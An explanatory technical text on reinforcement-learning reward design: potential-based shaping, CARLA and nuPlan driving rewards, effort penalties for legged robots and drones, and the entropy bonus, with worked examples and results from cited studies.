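Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the condition on the final state also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. If time runs out while the robot is in room B and the program doesn't take back the 5 points, the robot keeps them just for being there.

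### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the best policy in the environment that produces the rewards, not how a fixed policy performs in a different environment. If a builder swaps the two rooms after the robot has learned to go left, the robot still goes left and earns 8 points instead of 10, whether or not its designer used shaping.

Shaping can still affect robustness by influencing which of several equally good policies the robot learns in training. If both rooms paid 10 points, the potential of 5 would draw the robot to B early on, and it might never learn the way to A. This would cause problems only if something blocked the right corridor. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because both policies are optimal in training.

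The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. For algorithms that estimate the value of each action, adding a fixed potential has the same effect as adding it to the initial estimates. The potential is therefore only a first guess, which experience gradually overwrites, and its usefulness depends on the initial estimates it is added to. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, using the best possible potential, which is the true value of each square. When the initial estimates were 0, the agent quickly learned to reach the far corner. When they were 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. Estimates that are too high make the agent try every action everywhere, while estimates that are too low make it stick with the first actions it happens to try.

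Discounting can also make the early feedback misleading. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot moves from a state with a potential of 50 to a slightly better one with a potential of 50.4. The shaping reward is 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1, so the robot is penalized for an improvement. Later shaping terms make up for this, but early in training the robot learns from the penalty before it learns from those terms.

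Modern learning software can break the cancellation. Some programs limit every reward to between −1 and 1, so a rise of 5 in potential in a single step counts as only 1, while five later falls of 1 still count in full. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, Bahrpeyma (2026) notes that the classical guarantee covers potentials that stay fixed. Whether it holds in current systems depends on details such as how they rescale rewards and reuse old experience.

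### When the right corridor leads somewhere else

The terms cancel only if the program computes the shaping from the state the robot actually reaches. Suppose it instead stores the shaping as a fixed reward for each action, with 5 points for going right at the fork and −5 for leaving B. In the original building this makes no difference, because going right always leads to B.

Now a builder reroutes the right corridor to room D, which has a potential of 0 and gives a reward of 6 points. The robot still receives the stored 5 points for going right, but it never incurs the 5-point deduction for leaving B.

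| Reward | Left, to A | Right, to B (before) | Right, to D (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Shaping stored with the action | 10 | 5 + 8 − 5 = 8 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Shaping computed from the state reached | 10 | 8 | 6 |

A robot retrained with the stored reward would go right, because going right scores 11 and going left scores 10, but it would collect only 6 points of real reward. The old policy would have kept going left and collected 10, so retraining makes the policy worse in this case.

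Hand-written shaping usually avoids this mistake, since the program can simply look up the new state. The danger is greater with rewards that a program infers from demonstrations. Such a program often learns a reward for each combination of state and action, and it can't tell a plain reward from a shaped one, because both explain the demonstrations equally well. Fu and colleagues write the result as

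r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

where T(s, a) is the state that action a used to lead to. If the environment changes and T doesn't, the last two terms no longer form a potential-based shaping term. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, make the same point: the shaping is harmless only while the next state assumed in the reward matches the real one.

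Fu and colleagues' solution is to learn a reward that depends only on the state. Suppose the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment's states are sufficiently connected. They proved that if the learned reward leads to the right policy in the training environment, it does so under every other transition rule. They also proved that no other kind of reward can work under all transition rules.

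They tested this by inferring rewards in one environment and training new policies with them in another. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to run forwards after the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. With their state-only reward, it learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130 on average, compared with 316 when trained with the true reward. A policy copied from the original robot scored −59 and didn't move forwards. In a maze where the opening in a wall had moved from the left to the right, an agent trained with the state-only reward reached the goal. Agents trained with rewards that also depended on actions followed the old path, which was now blocked.

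Removing actions from the reward isn't enough by itself, though. An older inference method also failed on the disabled robot when the researchers restricted it to states, probably because it had learned poor rewards even for the original task. The restriction also lowers performance when the true reward depends on actions, as it does if the designer penalises motor effort. In one running task where the environment didn't change, Fu and colleagues' method scored about 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one.

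For this reason, Luo and colleagues consider the restriction too strict. Their method lets the reward depend on actions but first passes states and actions through a filter trained to remove information that would help predict the next state. On four simulated tasks with altered dynamics, the learned rewards led to higher returns than rewards from competing methods.

### Distance rewards and walls

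A correctly computed shaping term can still be a poor guide in a new layout. Distance to the goal works well in an open room. If a wall separates the robot from the goal, however, the robot may have to move away from the goal before it can get there, and the shaping term then discourages the first part of the correct route.

*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev et al., 2020) observed this in a small grid world. The agent had to collect materials and combine them into an axe, and it could see only the squares around it. It received 100 points for each completed task. Distance-based shaping subtracted 0.01 points per step for each unit of distance to the next item and added 1 point for picking up an item.

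The researchers compared this with changing the environment instead of the reward. At first they placed the materials close to the agent or made other characters bring them, then later withdrew this help. They always tested the agents in the original environment. When they added walls that turned the grid into a maze, agents trained with the distance reward did worse, while those trained in the helpful environment did best. When training never reset the agent to a starting position, the distance reward led it into corners, where it got stuck.

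The researchers trained the agents in the maze, so this experiment tests the shaping term in a new layout, not the robustness of a fixed policy. It does show that a designer who reuses a reward in a new layout has to check the shaping term as well as the task reward.

The distance term probably caused the failure by hindering learning, not by changing the best policy. On an 8 by 8 grid, two squares are at most 14 steps apart, so the term subtracts no more than about 0.14 points per step. Finishing the task earns 100 points, far more than a detour would lose. But an agent that hasn't yet received that reward learns only that walking round a wall increases the penalty.

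The shaping in this experiment wasn't potential-based, because the agent lost points at every step for being far away, whether or not it moved. A potential-based version would have preserved the optimal policy in the maze, but it would still have rewarded early moves towards the wall. Suppose the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, the goal is 2 metres away behind a wall, and the way round takes the agent 6 metres from the goal. The agent first loses 4 points and then gains 6. If it stops at the farthest point, it has experienced only the loss. Measuring the distance along the shortest open route would solve this, but the designer would have to recalculate it for every layout.

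Agents with shaped rewards also behaved oddly in a hunting task that required them to pick up an axe and then catch a deer. In one run, an agent trained with the distance reward walked up to the axe and then to the deer without touching either. Another agent earned 1 point for picking up an item and lost 100 for dropping it. It picked up the axe and then stood still until time ran out.

### A running humanoid

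Most early studies of potential-based shaping used grid worlds and other small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run and turn at commanded speeds. A policy trained with PPO controlled the robot's ten leg joints.

They first tuned a basic reward for following the commands smoothly and efficiently, then added three common shaping terms, which favoured an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and a symmetrical leg posture. In the direct version, the robot earned these rewards at every step for being in the right posture. In the potential-based version, it earned them only for improving its posture and lost them when its posture got worse.

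The basic reward and the two shaped rewards led to similar scores after ten training runs each. Potential-based shaping was slightly better and faster, but its consistency was the more useful difference. Its variance between runs was 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the basic reward alone.

Robots trained with the basic reward often ran with their legs turned inwards and fell during fast turns. The inward stance may have helped them avoid falling early in training, and they never unlearned it. Both kinds of shaping corrected this, so potential-based shaping did change which policy PPO found.

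Direct shaping influenced the robot's posture more than potential-based shaping did. With direct shaping, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target of 0.6 metres. With potential-based shaping, it averaged 0.639 metres and earned slightly more of the basic reward. The researchers had picked the height target by hand, so there was little reason to enforce it.

Potential-based shaping showed its clearest advantage when the weight of each shaping term was varied from a tenth to ten times its normal value. Its results barely changed. With heavily weighted direct shaping, the robot gave up performance on the basic reward to satisfy the shaping terms. The upright-body term reduced performance the most, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

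Jeon and colleagues departed from the theorem in one respect. They set γ to 1 in the shaping formula because training was unstable otherwise, while PPO still used a discount factor of 0.99. The potentials then no longer cancel exactly. Apart from the usual constant, the shaping adds

(1 − 0.99) × the discounted sum of the potentials of the states reached

which is the same as direct shaping at one hundredth of the weight. This helps explain why the weights mattered so little. Even at ten times the normal weight, the part that can change the best policy is only a tenth as strong as direct shaping at the normal weight.

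The researchers use "more robust" to mean that potential-based shaping is less sensitive to the choice of reward weights. They trained with random pushes and varied friction for every reward, but didn't compare the policies under conditions outside that range. A designer who has to retune the reward for a heavier robot would probably still benefit, because a wider range of reward weights would work.

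### The car that waited at green lights

Driving researchers disagree about how much shaping to use. Many of the strongest reinforcement learning drivers for the CARLA simulator use detailed rewards. Hand-written rules calculate a desired speed, position and heading at every moment, and the car gets more reward the closer it is to them. This immediate feedback on every movement makes learning easier, but the car also learns any mistakes in the rules.

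Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, argue for a much simpler reward. At each step t, the car receives

r_t = RC_t × (product of the penalty factors p_t) − T

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completed in that step, so a whole journey is worth at most 100 points. Each penalty factor is 1 if the car drives properly and lower if it doesn't. For instance, the speeding factor falls from 1 to 0 as the car goes from the speed limit to 8 km/h above it. Another factor is 0.5 when a collision is likely within a second. Serious violations, such as a collision or leaving the road, end the episode. T is an extra penalty of 1 point for collisions and red-light violations and is otherwise 0.

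The reward deliberately includes no guidance on how to drive, but it is not a good example of a safe task reward. A car that completes half its route without fault and then crashes scores 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car scores 0. The reward therefore ranks the crash above staying parked, which fails Knox and colleagues' check on preference order. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty T small because a larger one could teach an agent early in training not to drive.

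One example of harmful shaping comes from Roach, a widely used reinforcement learning driver with a detailed reward. At a red light, the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. Traffic lights in the CARLA simulator are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Some policies learned to wait at green lights until the lights turned red again.

Suppose a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5, and a car earns 1 point for each second at the desired speed, which is zero on red. A car that never leaves the light earns 30 points every 35 seconds and can't crash into anything. A car that drives on has to match the desired speed about 86% of the time to earn as much, which is hard early in training. In most training runs, the policy eventually stopped waiting through green lights, but even a fully trained policy slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a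 green light, then sped up after passing it.

Potential-based shaping would not have caused this problem. If the potential were higher at the light, the car would earn points for arriving, lose them on leaving, and earn nothing for waiting. Jaeger and colleagues' reward also prevents the problem, by limiting the total to 100 points and awarding them only for movement along the route.

### What happened when the batches grew

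Larger batches of driving experience give PPO a less noisy estimate of how to improve its policy, and they let researchers run many simulators in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues trained PPO with each reward at two batch sizes and measured the driving score. This score runs from 0 to 100, starting from the share of the route completed and falling with every violation. Each result below is an average over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

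| Reward | Batches of 256 | Batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed (Roach) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Simple | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With small batches, the detailed reward was better by 13 points. With larger batches, the simple reward improved by 17 points and the detailed one collapsed. On many routes, the policy trained with the detailed reward had learned not to drive, which still earned high rewards for position and heading. By the end of training, it had begun to accelerate but couldn't steer.

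Jaeger and colleagues suggest that the noise in small batches helps PPO escape such dead ends. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. With the batch size that suited each reward best, the results were fairly close, 34 against 38, so the table doesn't show that simple rewards are much better in that case. The advantage of the simple reward is that it allows much larger training runs.

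The researchers used this to increase the batch size to 16,384 and the training experience from 10 million steps to 300 million. The driving score rose from 31 to 64. They then compared their policy, also named CaRL, with four others on 36 routes in six CARLA towns. Roach and Think2Drive are reinforcement learning drivers with detailed rewards, PDM-Lite follows hand-written rules, and PlanT learned by imitating PDM-Lite.

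| Driver | Method | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning, detailed reward | 7 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning, detailed reward | 22 |
| PlanT | Imitation | 62 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning, simple reward | 64 |
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 |

PDM-Lite had the advantage of receiving information about upcoming hazards that a real car wouldn't have. CaRL also drove about 31% faster on average.

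CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach comes partly from differences other than the reward. Roach scored 22 with its original training settings, and better settings alone raised its score to 34. CaRL also had 30 times as much experience, a wider view of the road and an improved network. Nobody trained a controller with the detailed reward on the same scale, but performance with that reward collapsed at a batch size of 1,024, which suggests that doing so would have gone badly.

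These results are mainly about optimisation and benchmark performance. CaRL was tested in the towns where it had trained, on the same seven types of hazard, and not in new towns. The closest test to an environment shift was on nuPlan, a simulator that uses recorded real traffic. CaRL scored 91.3 when the other cars replayed their recorded journeys and 90.6 when they reacted to it, while the best imitation-based driver without added rules dropped from 89.6 to 82.7. That is a good sign for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show the effect of reward design, which would require comparing reinforcement learning drivers trained with different rewards.

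### The case for more detail

Jaeger and colleagues' own results provide some of the best arguments for detailed rewards. They found that detailed rewards had a 13-point advantage with small batches, which matters to anyone who can't run dozens of simulators at once. They also warn that their reward may not suit algorithms such as SAC, which rely more on feedback from individual steps than PPO does.

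Even the simple reward has six rules for ending an episode and five kinds of penalty factor, one of which combines six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning. Another factor rewards the car for staying near the centre of its lane. Without it, the car learned to drive but ignored the lanes. This factor is arguably the kind of hint about how to drive that the reward was supposed to avoid.

The reward also needed a change before it worked on nuPlan. Scenes there last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. Crashing after finishing the route did not reduce the reward, so the policies drove aggressively. The researchers added a bonus for every step the car survived, which made up 60 of the 100 points available. The original reward had relied on the episode ending at the destination, although it appears to make no assumptions about the simulator.

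They then tried a more detailed reward on nuPlan. They added separate rewards for speed, comfort and time to collision, with the same weights as nuPlan's scoring system, instead of multiplying progress by a factor for each. The score rose by about 2.5 points, to 93.9 with replayed traffic and 93.1 with reactive traffic, although this policy also had twice as much training. In preliminary tests, the same kind of reward made driving in CARLA worse.

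The difference comes from how the two simulators start a scenario. A stationary car receives the full score for speed, comfort and avoiding collisions, so the reward encourages standing still in CARLA. On nuPlan, the car starts at the human driver's speed, and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops. It therefore has to drive, and it learns that driving earns a higher reward. Testing this reward only on nuPlan would not have revealed the problem.

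Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025), in *V-Max*, compared three levels of detail directly. They used SAC and recorded traffic from the Waymo dataset, and trained three policies with each reward:

- The safety reward subtracts 1 point for a collision, for leaving the road or for running a red light.
- The navigation reward also adds 0.2 points for each step in which the car makes progress, and subtracts 0.6 for being off its route.
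- The behaviour reward further adds 0.5 points for comfortable driving and a term for driving at the speed limit, and subtracts 0.6 for exceeding it.

| Reward | Episodes without failure | Collisions | Progress compared with the human driver | Comfort score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 96.7% | 2.2% | 79% | 57 | 0.67 |
| Navigation | 97.3% | 1.8% | 165% | 50 | 0.86 |
| Behaviour | 96.2% | 2.5% | 200% | 35 | 0.83 |

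Adding a reward for progress clearly helped without making the car less safe. The further terms increased progress again but also led to more collisions. It's doubtful whether covering twice the distance of a human driver in the same time is an improvement. Comfort was lowest under the only reward function that included it, probably because the incentive to drive fast was stronger. The differences in safety are small given only three training runs per reward function, but the changes in progress and comfort are large.

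The middle reward is much like Jaeger and colleagues' design, since both reward progress and penalize serious violations. The two studies therefore disagree less than they might seem to. Both found that a policy needs a steady reward for progress, and that additional terms can lead it away from the task.

The safety reward also depends on the traffic, though this can't be seen in the scores. If the other drivers stopped in time, a parked car would never lose a point. The policy probably learned to drive because the recorded cars don't react and would hit it from behind if it stopped. Jaeger and colleagues criticize an earlier reward without a progress term for the same reason. In traffic that reacts, the safety reward could produce a car that never moves.

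Charraut and colleagues tested their policies under an environment shift by training on one dataset and driving on another. The policy trained on Waymo data completed 97.3% of Waymo episodes without failure but only 87.7% of nuPlan episodes. For the policy trained on nuPlan data, the rate fell from 95.3% on nuPlan to 76.8% on Waymo. They used the navigation reward throughout, so these drops measure the effect of new roads and traffic. Neither study set out to test whether a simpler or more detailed reward would have reduced them.

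## Penalising effort and abrupt actions

Rewards for walking and flying robots usually include penalties for effort and for sudden changes of command. These penalties apply at every step and depend on how the robot moves rather than what it achieves. They reduce energy use and wear. They also discourage rapid, forceful bursts of movement, which policies easily learn in simulators but real motors can't reproduce.

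### Movements that only simulated motors can make

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, in a simulator with a built-in motor model. At each time step, this model calculated the position the motor had to reach and moved it there. The simulated motor therefore stayed steady however strongly the controller reacted to errors, while a real motor with the same settings could oscillate. The simulator also carried out commands and returned measurements instantly, whereas the real robot's walking controller received measurements 15 to 19 milliseconds late. Policies that worked in simulation often oscillated on the robot and then failed.

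Drones have the same problem. *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* (2024) describes policies that learn aggressive commands because these improve the score in simulation, although a real drone can't carry them out and may become unstable. According to *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), jerky flight also strains the rotors and transfers badly between drones with different thrust or weight distribution.

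### The common terms

Let τ be the torque (turning force) at a joint, ω the joint's speed, and a its command from the policy. Each penalty adds up a quantity over all the joints and multiplies the sum by a weight w:

- torque penalty = w × Σ τ²
- energy penalty = w × Σ τω
- acceleration penalty = w × Σ (change in ω per second)²
- action-rate penalty = w × Σ (a now − a one step ago)²

Because the action-rate penalty squares each change, it favours gradual movement. Suppose a controller changes the command to each of a robot's 12 joints from −1 to 1, and the penalty weight w is 0.01. The penalty is 12 × 2² × 0.01 = 0.48 points if the change happens in one step, but only 0.048 points in total if it is spread over ten equal steps.

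The right penalty weight depends on the robot. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) lists the weights used for seven walking robots. The torque weight is 0.00001 for ANYmal, a robot of about 50 kilograms, and 0.0002 for three smaller four-legged robots. If each of ANYmal's 12 joints produces 40 newton-metres, the robot loses 0.19 points per step, compared with a maximum of 1 point for moving at the commanded speed. With a torque weight of 0.0002, it would lose 3.8 points and do better by barely moving.

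Torque and energy penalties measure different things. When a joint holds a crouch, it doesn't move, so its mechanical power τω is zero, but the motor still heats up. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) gives electrical data for one robot's hip motor, which imply that holding 50 newton-metres without moving wastes about 240 watts. The paper's energy term therefore adds this heat, which grows with the square of the torque, to the mechanical power.

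Designers also have to decide how to count braking, when a joint absorbs energy and τω is negative. Tan and colleagues took the absolute value of total power, so net braking also counted as effort. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) penalises only positive work, because absorbing energy can help a walking robot stay stable. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) adds a penalty when braking power at the knees exceeds 150 watts. Its simulator only capped excessive torque, which policies could exploit in deep crouches, but the same movement could trip the real robot's overcurrent protection.

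A hard limit is an alternative to a weighted penalty. *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026) ends the training episode if the commands change by more than a set amount in one step. The designer must choose a threshold instead of a weight, and the robot receives no penalty even for changes just below that threshold.

### What an effort penalty protects against

A system with a single variable is enough to show that an effort penalty can make a controller more robust to some changes and less robust to others. Let x be how far a balancing machine leans from upright. Without control, the lean grows by 10% per step. The controller pushes back with a command u proportional to the lean:

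x′ = 1.1x + u, with u = −Kx

so x′ = (1.1 − K)x. The lean shrinks if 1.1 − K is between −1 and 1, which means that K must be between 0.1 and 2.1.

Suppose the reward at each step is −(x² + wu²), where w is the weight on effort. If effort is nearly free, the best choice is K = 1.1, which removes the whole lean in one step. If effort is very costly, the best controller is the one that stabilises the machine with the least total effort. Starting from a lean of 1, the squared commands add up to

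K² / [1 − (1.1 − K)²]

Total effort is smallest when 1.1 − K = 1/1.1, which gives K ≈ 0.19. A smaller K would use more effort because the lean would last longer. An intermediate weight of w = 1 gives K ≈ 0.70.

If a controller stays fixed but the motor has m times its nominal strength, the lean shrinks only if mK is between 0.1 and 2.1, so m must be between 0.1/K and 2.1/K. If the machine instead becomes more unstable, so that a larger number a replaces 1.1, the lean still shrinks as long as a is less than 1 + K.

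If the controller sees the lean one step late, the equation becomes

x(t + 1) = 1.1x(t) − Kx(t − 1)

Solutions of the form x(t) = zᵗ must satisfy z² − 1.1z + K = 0. The two roots multiply to K, so if K is greater than 1, at least one root has magnitude greater than 1 and the lean grows. Checking the remaining cases shows the machine is stable when K is between 0.1 and 1.

| | Effort nearly free (K = 1.1) | Moderate (K = 0.70) | Effort very costly (K = 0.19) |
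|---|---|---|---|
| Lean after one step, starting from 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Weakest motor tolerated (nominal = 1) | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Strongest motor tolerated | 1.9 | 3.0 | 11 |
| Largest growth factor a tolerated | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.19 |
| One-step delay | Unstable | Stable | Stable |

With the delay, the controller with K = 1.1 corrects a lean that has already gone. If the lean has been 1 for two steps, it then goes to 0, −1.1, −1.21, −0.12, 1.20 and 1.45, and the swings keep growing. The gentle controller is stable with either the delay or a motor ten times too strong, but it fails if a weak battery halves the motor's strength or a load raises the growth factor to 1.2.

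The weight on effort should therefore depend on which changes the designer expects. A moderate weight is a good compromise here, since the controller tolerates the delay and loses only part of its protection against weak motors and greater instability. In Doyle's example, too, the margin for stronger motors shrank as the weight on errors increased relative to the weight on effort.

### Gaits from a single energy term

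Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested how much a single energy term could do. They trained a 12-kilogram four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, with this reward at each step:

r = 20 × target speed − 20 × |speed − target speed| − (sideways speed)² − (turning rate)² − 0.04 × Σ τω

The first term is a survival bonus. A robot that stands still receives the bonus and loses the same amount for being too slow, so it scores 0.

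The researchers trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds. The robot learned to walk at 0.375 m/s, trot at 0.9 m/s and bounce at 1.5 m/s, although nobody had programmed these gaits. At the walking speed, it used about a third as much energy per metre as a model predictive controller with a fixed walking pattern. Without the energy term, the robot tapped the ground rapidly with its feet under every policy, and under one it fell off the simulated terrain after 4 seconds. The researchers concluded that such tapping wouldn't transfer to the real robot and could burn out its motors.

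With the energy term, the robot also reduced its torques, foot slip and changes in action during training, even though the reward had no separate penalties for them. A single energy term can therefore have much of the same effect as several other penalties.

On the real A1, the feet touched the ground in the same order as in simulation, and the average speeds were 0.40, 0.91 and 1.71 m/s. The robot also walked and trotted with a 1 kg load, twice the largest load in training for these gaits.

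The energy term was only one reason for this success. The robot had trained on uneven ground, with varied friction, load and motor strength. During deployment, a second network estimated such conditions from the robot's recent movements and passed the estimate to the policy. When the researchers kept the energy term but trained on flat ground, all ten training runs produced unstable gaits. There is good evidence that the energy term changed the gait, but the study doesn't measure how much it contributed to the transfer to hardware.

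An energy term that works on one robot may also be too weak for another. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) found that the energy term alone wasn't enough to control the behaviour of the Unitree Go1, probably because that robot is light for the power of its motors. The paper therefore added other reward terms.

### Four reward terms or fourteen penalties

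If effort penalties make up for badly simulated motors, a more accurate simulator should need fewer of them. Bjelonic and colleagues tested this. They held each robot in the air, recorded about 20 seconds of leg movements, and searched for the simulator settings that best reproduced the recording. They fitted the inertia, damping, friction and position error of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 values for a robot with 12 joints. On ANYmal, the fitted delay was 7.5 milliseconds.

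They then trained policies with only four reward terms, for following the commanded speed, saving energy, avoiding collisions and putting the feet down gently. They varied the terrain and ground friction and pushed the robot at random, but didn't randomise the robot's own physics.

ANYmal walked 4.1 kilometres on one battery charge with the new policy, compared with 2.6 kilometres for an earlier version of the robot with an older controller. Energy use per unit of weight and distance fell by 32%. Bjelonic and colleagues credit straighter knees, which they say the policy could adopt because it didn't have to prepare for many different versions of the robot. Some of the gain may come from the newer hardware or the different test conditions.

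Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, used a much longer reward for the Go1, with five positive terms and 14 penalties. The penalties include torque, joint speed, acceleration, changes of action, foot slip and foot force. They gave changes of action and departures from the normal stance higher weights than other researchers had, and report that this improved performance at high speeds. On hardware, the robot reached 2 m/s and stayed on its feet after three increasingly hard kicks.

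The two rewards differ less than their number of terms suggests, since the energy term in the short reward already covers torque and joint speed. Bjelonic and colleagues also added a rule outside the reward that stops commands from pushing a joint past its limit, while Dowdy and Chagas Vaz discouraged this with their largest penalty. Both controllers transferred successfully, but the projects used different robots and training conditions, so comparing them can't show whether the extra penalties were necessary.

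A better test is to keep the reward fixed and change the simulator. Bjelonic and colleagues trained three policies for the ANYmal robot with identical rewards, without varying the robot's physics during training. The policy trained without a motor model failed within about 3 seconds of walking forwards, and a crane had to catch the robot. The other two, one trained with the fitted simulator and one with a neural network that imitated the motors, both walked at about 0.85 m/s.

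Tan and colleagues had found much the same with a reward for distance minus an energy penalty. They trained 100 controllers in each of three simulators and tried the best three from each on the robot. Controllers from the basic simulator performed poorly, even when trained with random pushes to prepare them for disturbances. Controllers trained with random pushes in a simulator with accurate motors and delays did about as well on the robot as in simulation. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz used a long list of penalties but still needed a learned motor model, and they report significant trouble with transfer before adding it.

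In these tests, effort penalties did not compensate for a poor motor model. Heavier penalties might have helped with some errors, as they do with the delay in the one-variable example. But none of the three teams compared several penalty weights in both a poor and an accurate simulator, which would show how far heavier penalties can make up for an inaccurate simulator.

These penalties are still needed when the simulation is accurate. The humanoid with the penalty on braking power was also trained with fitted motor models and varied physics. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) describes a separate reward for drones that would fly in the real world. This reward penalised changes of action more heavily and gave less incentive to correct tiny errors in position and speed.

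An accurate simulator can also make learning harder. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, point out that a robot twice as large in every dimension needs joints 16 times as stiff, while its motors produce only about 8 times the torque. Random commands early in training then quickly reach the torque limits, and the robot learns little from them. They trained a humanoid in a simplified simulator without friction, delays or torque limits, then trained a second policy to imitate its movements in an accurate one. This is a position paper with one case study, so it doesn't establish how often the extra step is worthwhile.

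### Saving effort by not doing the task

A legged robot can save effort most easily by standing still. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) reports that low penalties on torque and joint speed lead to unnatural movements, while high penalties lead to standing.

Penalties may lead a robot to settle for standing still even if walking well would score more. Suppose a robot earns 0.1 points per step for standing. A robot still learning to walk earns 0.3 points for moving roughly as commanded but loses 0.6 to penalties, for a total of −0.3, so it scores better by stopping. A skilled walker earns 0.9 and loses 0.2, for a total of 0.7.

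Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues saw a milder version of this with a Unitree Go2 (*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They penalised joint acceleration, changes of action and foot slip. The robot dragged its feet less, but it tried a narrower range of movements in training and performed worse in later tests. They suspect the penalties favoured staying still. Performance recovered when they steered training towards speeds and poses the robot had rarely tried.

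Penalties can also lead a policy to fail early or delay the task. In *Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions* (2021), an energy penalty made the reward mostly negative for one type of policy, which learned to end its episodes early. The researchers cut the penalty's weight from 0.37 to 0.037 to keep the reward positive.

*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) rewarded a robot only for its position at the end of an episode but penalised effort throughout. The robot learned to wait and then sprint to the target at the last moment, because discounting shrinks later penalties. With γ = 0.99, delaying a walk by 300 steps reduces its effort penalty from 10 points to about 0.5, as valued at the start of the episode. Even a sprint that takes three times as much effort then loses fewer points than walking immediately. A robot that leaves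 so late also has no time to spare if the ground is slower than in training.

### Too little force

A policy can do its task efficiently in training and still push too weakly when conditions get harder. In the one-variable example, suppose friction absorbs the first 0.3 units of every command. The machine then settles at a lean of

0.3 / (K − 0.1)

The strong controller (K = 1.1) holds the lean at 0.3 and the moderate one at about 0.5. The gentle controller lets the lean reach 3.3, by which point a real machine would probably have fallen. In a simulator without this friction, the designer would see only that the gentle controller used less effort.

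*Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) found a similar effect on difficult terrain. Its policy adds corrections to movements that a four-legged robot has learned on flat ground, and a penalty limits the size of those corrections. The researchers compared six penalty weights between 0 and 100. All six policies did well on nearly flat ground, but weights above about 10 made the robot less efficient on higher steps and steeper slopes. This evidence is indirect because the penalty limits how far the robot departs from its usual movements, not how hard it pushes.

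Tests on easy ground would miss both problems. To set the weight well, a designer should test the policy with the steepest slope, heaviest load and weakest battery the robot is likely to meet, and with added delay.

### Introducing penalties gradually

To keep a robot from settling for standing still, designers often start with small penalties and increase them during training. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses

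r = speed reward − k × penalties

where k rises steadily from 0 to 1. With k at 0.1, the beginner in the earlier example would score 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.24 for moving, which is better than the 0.1 for standing. By the time k reaches 1, the robot should have learned to walk with less effort. Like potential-based shaping, the schedule leaves the best policy unchanged, because the final reward is the same as without it.

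Bjelonic and colleagues increase their penalties quickly at first and then more slowly:

k = 1 − 0.5^(n/500)

Here n is the number of training iterations so far. The penalties for energy use and hard footsteps reach half their full weight after 500 iterations, three quarters after 1,000 and about 94% after 2,000. The collision penalty applies in full from the start. The paper notes that the right pace depends on the task.

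Agents that start training with a simpler penalty can learn habits that later penalties don't remove. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained simulated pedestrians to reach their goals with little energy. In most scenes, the best method was to begin with a simple penalty for walking too fast and switch to the energy-based reward later. The exception was a scene with a moving car, where pedestrians who began with the simple penalty learned to hurry across in front of the car and had trouble unlearning this after the switch. Those trained to save energy from the beginning waited for the car to pass or walked behind it.

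## Rewarding randomness in the policy's actions

The entropy bonus rewards random choices, which keeps the policy using alternatives that are almost as good as the best one. A policy that always takes the same route fails when something closes that route. Effort penalties don't solve this problem, because they make a robot's movements gentler without giving it a second way to do its task. Researchers developed the entropy bonus mainly to help policies explore during training, but theorists have since proved guarantees about its effect on robustness, which sets it apart from the usual penalties and shaping terms.

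### Two routes and a temperature

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For a policy that takes action a with probability π(a), it is

H = −Σ π(a) × ln π(a)

A policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0. One that tosses a fair coin between two actions has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. With the bonus, training maximises the average of

Σ (r + α × H)

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode. The number α, known as the temperature, sets how much randomness is worth compared with reward.

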